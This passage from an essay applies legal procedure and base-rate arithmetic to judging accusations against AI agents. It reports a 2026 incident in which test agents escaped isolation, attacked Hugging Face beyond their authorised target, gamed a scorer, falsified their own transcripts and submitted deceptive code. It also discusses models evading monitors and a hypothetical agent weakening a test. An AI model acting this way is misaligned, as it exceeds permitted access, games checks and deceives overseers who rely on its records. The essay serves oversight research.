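A copy of the coding agent wouldn't help with private information, because it would have only the information in the records of the disputed job. The copy might guess how an agent like itself would have reasoned, but the manager couldn't check the guess.

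The company could give the original instruction to 100 fresh copies of the agent, which a court cannot do with a human defendant. Without mentioning the dispute, it could ask each copy whether "update the tests where needed" allows it to relax the one-cent limit. An honest misreading would become more plausible if 60 said yes, and less plausible if only two did. The answers would be evidence of how such agents usually read the instruction, but the disputed agent might still have read it correctly and cheated. The copies' answers might also differ from how they would act in the middle of a difficult job.

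Findley proposes that the two sides in a case jointly guide the search for evidence but still argue against each other. Lawyers would also alternate between prosecuting and defending. For the weakened test, the watchdog and the agent could each list the records they want, and the manager could collect everything on both lists before either side argued. This would stop one side from deciding alone what to search for, although a guilty agent would have no reason to list a damaging record that the watchdog didn't know about.

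### Compelled disclosure

The most direct legal remedy for private information is discovery, which makes the party that has the information hand it over. Whitebread's *Discovery* explains that American civil courts have broad powers to obtain material that only one party holds. Criminal courts have much narrower powers, and in 1977 the Supreme Court held that there is no general constitutional right to discovery in a criminal case. Prosecutors must still disclose important evidence that favours the defence.

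A company can gather more evidence about an AI agent than a court can about a person. It can copy the agent's files, its messages, the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote down. But it has to save these records before anyone makes an accusation, keep them where the agent can't edit them, and let the watchdog read them. The records must also be reliably connected to what the agent did, and a written chain of reasoning may not be.

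*Lessons from Inquisitorialism* (Slobogin, 2014) proposes requiring defendants to testify, though not under oath, as one of three changes that would make American trials more inquisitorial. The equivalent for the coding agent would be a duty to answer the manager's questions. This duty is easy to impose, but it gives the manager another statement to judge, and the lie-detection results suggest that such statements have little value unless other evidence can confirm or contradict them.

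When disclosure is voluntary, the judge should be suspicious of a party that withholds evidence it could have shown. Montero and Sheth note in *Naivety about hidden information* that people in experiments are not suspicious enough. They found the same in their own experiment, even when participants could consult others or when the task used familiar hygiene ratings. A manager may therefore be too lenient with an agent that withholds a log it could have produced. If the log is required, the manager doesn't have to infer anything from its absence.

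### Cross-examination

Cross-examination lets one side question the other side's witness. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, point out that there is little empirical evidence that it helps discover the truth, though lawyers have long praised it for this. In their mathematical model, parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. The cross-examiner tries to convince the judge that the witness has withheld evidence, and an honest witness sometimes fails the cross-examination.

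A simplified example shows how this can leave the judge no better off. Suppose that of 100 parties who present favourable evidence, 70 are honest and deserve to win, while 30 have hidden something and deserve to lose. A judge who believes them all makes 30 mistakes. A cross-examiner who wants as many parties as possible to look dishonest chooses questions that trip up 20 of the dishonest parties and 20 of the honest ones. A party that is tripped up is then as likely to be dishonest as honest. If the judge rules against all 40 of them, the judge still makes 30 mistakes, by believing 10 dishonest parties and rejecting 20 honest ones.

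If each party's own lawyer can then ask further questions (re-examination), this restores the credibility of 12 of the honest parties who failed and 4 of the dishonest ones. The judge now wrongly believes 14 parties and wrongly rejects 8, so total errors fall to 22. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination without re-examination makes decisions worse overall, because parties who expect to lose under questioning also put less effort into finding evidence. Re-examination makes the questioning informative, but some of that discouragement remains, so the combination can make decisions better or worse overall.

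The coding agent should therefore be able to explain its answers after the watchdog questions it. The company could also adapt a proposal for sexual assault hearings at American universities, in which the accused submits questions to a neutral examiner who decides which to ask. Here the watchdog would submit questions and the manager would choose among them. This might prevent some of the rhetorical attacks that trained critics have learned to make, but a manager who doesn't read code could reject a good technical question by mistake.

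Cross-examination also depends on lies producing detectable signs in the answers, such as contradictions. A human liar may forget an earlier answer, but a language model can refer back to the whole transcript. Questioning several restored copies separately, as police do with suspects, would prevent them from coordinating their answers. However, copies with the same saved notes might all repeat the same false story. Contradictions are also hard to interpret, because an honest model may not be able to describe accurately how it reached a decision. Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' story debates, so a company would need to test whether hostile questioning of an AI system improves accuracy.

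### The burden of proof

If disclosure and cross-examination fail to produce the missing fact, the manager still has to decide, and a burden of proof determines which side loses. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could rule for a side only when it has positively proved its point. A claim would then no longer count as proven just because the opponent didn't answer it, even in disputes where the opponent could have.

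How much proof to require depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let a be the cost of condemning an innocent agent, b the cost of clearing a guilty one, and p the probability of guilt. Condemning the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and clearing it has an expected cost of pb. Condemning is the cheaper choice when

p > a/(a + b).

If condemning an innocent agent is nine times as bad as clearing a guilty one, the manager should require a probability of guilt above 90% before condemning. If clearing a guilty agent is nine times as bad as condemning an innocent one, the threshold falls to 10%. An agent with a 30% chance of guilt would keep its access under the first standard and lose it under the second. To use either standard, the company needs an estimate of how often such accusations are true.

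The manager could also justify a lighter penalty on weaker evidence. For example, requiring approval for the agent's future changes to tests is much less disruptive than withdrawing it from service. The finding can be narrower too. If the company forbids agents to relax a test limit without written approval, the manager needs to establish only that the agent relaxed the limit and that nobody approved it in writing. Both facts can be in the logs, and the agent's account of its intentions would then matter only if the manager was considering a heavier penalty.

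## Real investigations of AI incidents and the share of accusations that are true

A burden of proof is useful only if the company has evidence to weigh. An attack in July 2026 left far more evidence than a company would have for most accusations. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

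Two reports on the attack appeared on August 26. Three outside investigators wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other report is OpenAI's technical report. Both reports state that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, so this is not a case of an AI system denying an accusation. The difficult questions were about what the agents knew and wanted.

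### What the records settled

Investigators used system records to establish who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies had gathered this evidence separately, and none of it depended on the agents' explanations. A log of who changed the one-cent limit would be similar evidence in the dispute over the weakened test.

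The agents' messages showed how they had worked together. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its written reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself as it works. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators had an AI system look for who sent 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages and a likely sender for six more.

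The agents' written reasoning helped establish whether they knew they were exceeding their task, which logs can't establish. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). METR found many such remarks and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task, although this search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. One agent called the attack malicious and decided not to take part, so a verdict against the whole group would have been unfair to that agent.

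Some of METR's other findings are inferences. Its estimate that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack comes from a language model that read the transcripts and classified what each agent did. The conclusion about motive required even more interpretation.

### The disagreement about motive

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour, and it doesn't rely on anything the agents wrote about their motives.

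The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

METR has a good argument. The agents had already found a way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it improperly. A stolen answer would not have solved that problem, but information about the scorer might have. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so an investigator who knew this and had only the logs would have had little reason to consider METR's explanation.

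The figures behind the conclusion are weaker. METR used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 got both labels. They then picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. It also says the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could want another's records for either reason.

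METR is probably right about the group, but its evidence doesn't establish any particular agent's motive. In a debate about one agent's motive, both sides could support their case with accurate quotations from its reasoning. The story experiments avoided this problem by using only questions on which careful readers agreed.

The answer would also affect what OpenAI should do next. Hiding the solutions better might prevent another attack if the agents were trying to get the solutions. But if they were trying to fool the scorer, they might behave the same way in a test with no solutions to steal.

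### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI controlled most of the evidence about its own agents. It set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had developed in training. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, while METR acknowledges, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation, including the causes, could take weeks or months. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

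OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions during drafting and editing.

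A commenter on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* extremely restrictive, and wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents.

Better access changed the findings. An earlier draft relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later calculated contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set. They learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI deserves credit for handing over evidence that made its agents look worse, but the investigators had no power to require it.

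### Falsified transcripts

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record show something that had not happened. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique. METR found no agent using it to hide something important, but couldn't rule out subtler falsification.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. However, METR guesses that if OpenAI had used a scorer to check for cheating, the scorer would have read transcripts like these.

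If a transcript had been falsified, a debater could mislead the judge even with quotations verified word for word. A company would also need to compare the transcript with a second record that the agent can't alter.

### Reasoning that gives less away

The agents in July wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer. METR isn't sure why, but the agents seem to have thought that the scorer would not read their reasoning. A search of the transcripts found no sign that they had tried to manipulate that reasoning. They also had no obvious reason to invent incriminating remarks, so the remarks are fairly good evidence. If the coding agent had written before the edit that the invoices were still wrong but a looser test would pass, that would be much stronger evidence of intent than anything it said after the watchdog's accusation.

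Innocent remarks, or a lack of incriminating ones, are weaker evidence, and may be weaker still for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a warning that its written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as calling the decrease "substantial".

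OpenAI says Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade them. The company found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning within ordinary text. It also says Astra is less likely to break safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack.

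Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a network repeats some of its internal processing. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts are more worried about later models, because they expect other companies to take the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

The earlier example of the watchdog's silence roughly shows how this would affect an accusation. The watchdog could prove guilt 80% of the time, so its failure to do so lowered the probability of guilt from 30% to about 8%. If guilty agents' reasoning reveals their guilt only 40% of the time, finding nothing incriminating lowers the probability from 30% to only about 20%. A manager who hadn't noticed the change would clear agents too readily.

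### Errors in AI-generated reports

METR had too many transcripts for people to read in full, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. These analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were describing, and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the plan. About 5% of the attackers were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

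In one of the searches, GPT-5.6 Sol looked through the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. It returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. The sample is small and the behaviour was not misconduct, but a search for any rare behaviour can also return many false reports.

If each of the ten cases came from a different transcript, the search wrongly flagged only four to seven of the nearly 1,300 transcripts without the behaviour, a false-positive rate of about 0.3% to 0.5%. About half of a search's reports can therefore be wrong even when it flags a very small share of innocent agents.

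Other searches missed genuine cases. The search for falsified records missed several, including some by the agent that had started the main message board. The results also depended on how an offence was defined. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches put the figure at around 50%.

People can also dismiss a report that is true. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On June 27, for example, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's new rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a run to continue. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they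 can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### When most upheld accusations are false

Suppose a company receives 1,000 accusations against its agents and 50 of them (5%) are true. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time. A judge with that accuracy on both true and false accusations would uphold 44 of the 50 true ones and 114 of the 950 false ones. Only 28% of the 158 upheld accusations would be true. Someone who rejected every accusation would be right more often, 95% of the time, but would never catch a guilty agent.

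If half of the accusations are true, the same judge upholds 440 true ones and 60 false ones, so 88% of upheld accusations are true. The judge is just as accurate as before, but a guilty verdict is much more reliable.

In general, let b be the base rate, s the share of true accusations that the judge upholds, and f the share of false ones. The share of upheld accusations that are true is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

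If 5% of accusations are true, most upheld accusations are true only when s is more than 19 times f. In the example, s is only about seven times f.

The share of accusations that are true depends partly on how often agents misbehave. In an OpenAI evaluation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. These results come from one difficult test, but they suggest that rates of misbehaviour can vary greatly between models.

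The share of accusations that are true also depends on the accuser. Suppose a watchdog reports 80% of the jobs in which an agent misbehaves and 5% of the jobs in which it doesn't. If agents misbehave in 48% of jobs, about 94% of the watchdog's reports are true. If they misbehave in only 1%, about 14% are true. A company that switched to better-behaved agents could therefore find that its watchdog's reports had become less trustworthy, even though the watchdog had not changed. Rewarding the watchdog for upheld accusations could make this worse by encouraging false ones.

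These calculations assume that the judge is wrong equally often on true and false accusations, which the experiments did not test. In the story debates, judges chose between two answers, neither of which was an accusation. The following table compares three hypothetical judges who would all be right 88% of the time if half of the accusations were true.

| Judge | True accusations upheld | False accusations upheld | Upheld accusations that are true, 5% base rate | Upheld accusations that are true, 50% base rate |
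|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to convict | 78% | 2% | 67% | 98% |
| Equal error rates | 88% | 12% | 28% | 88% |
| Quick to convict | 98% | 22% | 19% | 82% |

If 5% of accusations are true, an accusation upheld by the first judge is more than three times as likely to be true as one upheld by the third. A company would need to measure how often a judge upholds false accusations and how often the judge rejects true ones before relying on the judge's verdicts.

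### Declining to decide and requiring more proof

A judge can avoid some mistakes by declining to decide uncertain cases. The next table uses the abstention result from Khan and colleagues' debates (65% of cases decided, 94% of those correctly). Another untested assumption is that these rates are the same for true and false accusations. The table also includes an invented higher burden of proof, under which the judge upholds 60% of true accusations and 2% of false ones. Each row describes 1,000 accusations.

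| Rule | Base rate | True accusations upheld | False accusations upheld | True accusations not upheld | Upheld accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case | 5% | 44 | 114 | 6 | 28% |
| Set aside uncertain cases | 5% | 31 | 37 | 19 | 45% |
| Higher burden of proof | 5% | 30 | 19 | 20 | 61% |
| Decide every case | 50% | 440 | 60 | 60 | 88% |
| Set aside uncertain cases | 50% | 306 | 20 | 194 | 94% |
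| Higher burden of proof | 50% | 300 | 10 | 200 | 97% |

If judges set aside uncertain cases, 350 accusations are left undecided at either base rate. When the base rate is 5%, only 17 or 18 of these are true. The company could investigate them further, but if it dropped them, it would miss those 17 or 18 cases of misconduct. Setting cases aside also helps only if judges are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong, and the COVID-19 experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are.

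The higher burden of proof is a much better trade-off when true accusations are rare. When 5% of accusations are true, it protects 95 more innocent agents than deciding every case does, and misses 14 more guilty ones. When 50% are true, it protects only 50 more innocent agents and misses 140 more guilty ones.

Pausing a run can require far less proof than a guilty verdict. If failing to stop a dangerous run is 20 times as bad as pausing a harmless one, the threshold for a pause under the earlier formula is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. An alert with a 5% chance of being true would then justify a pause before anyone had heard the arguments.
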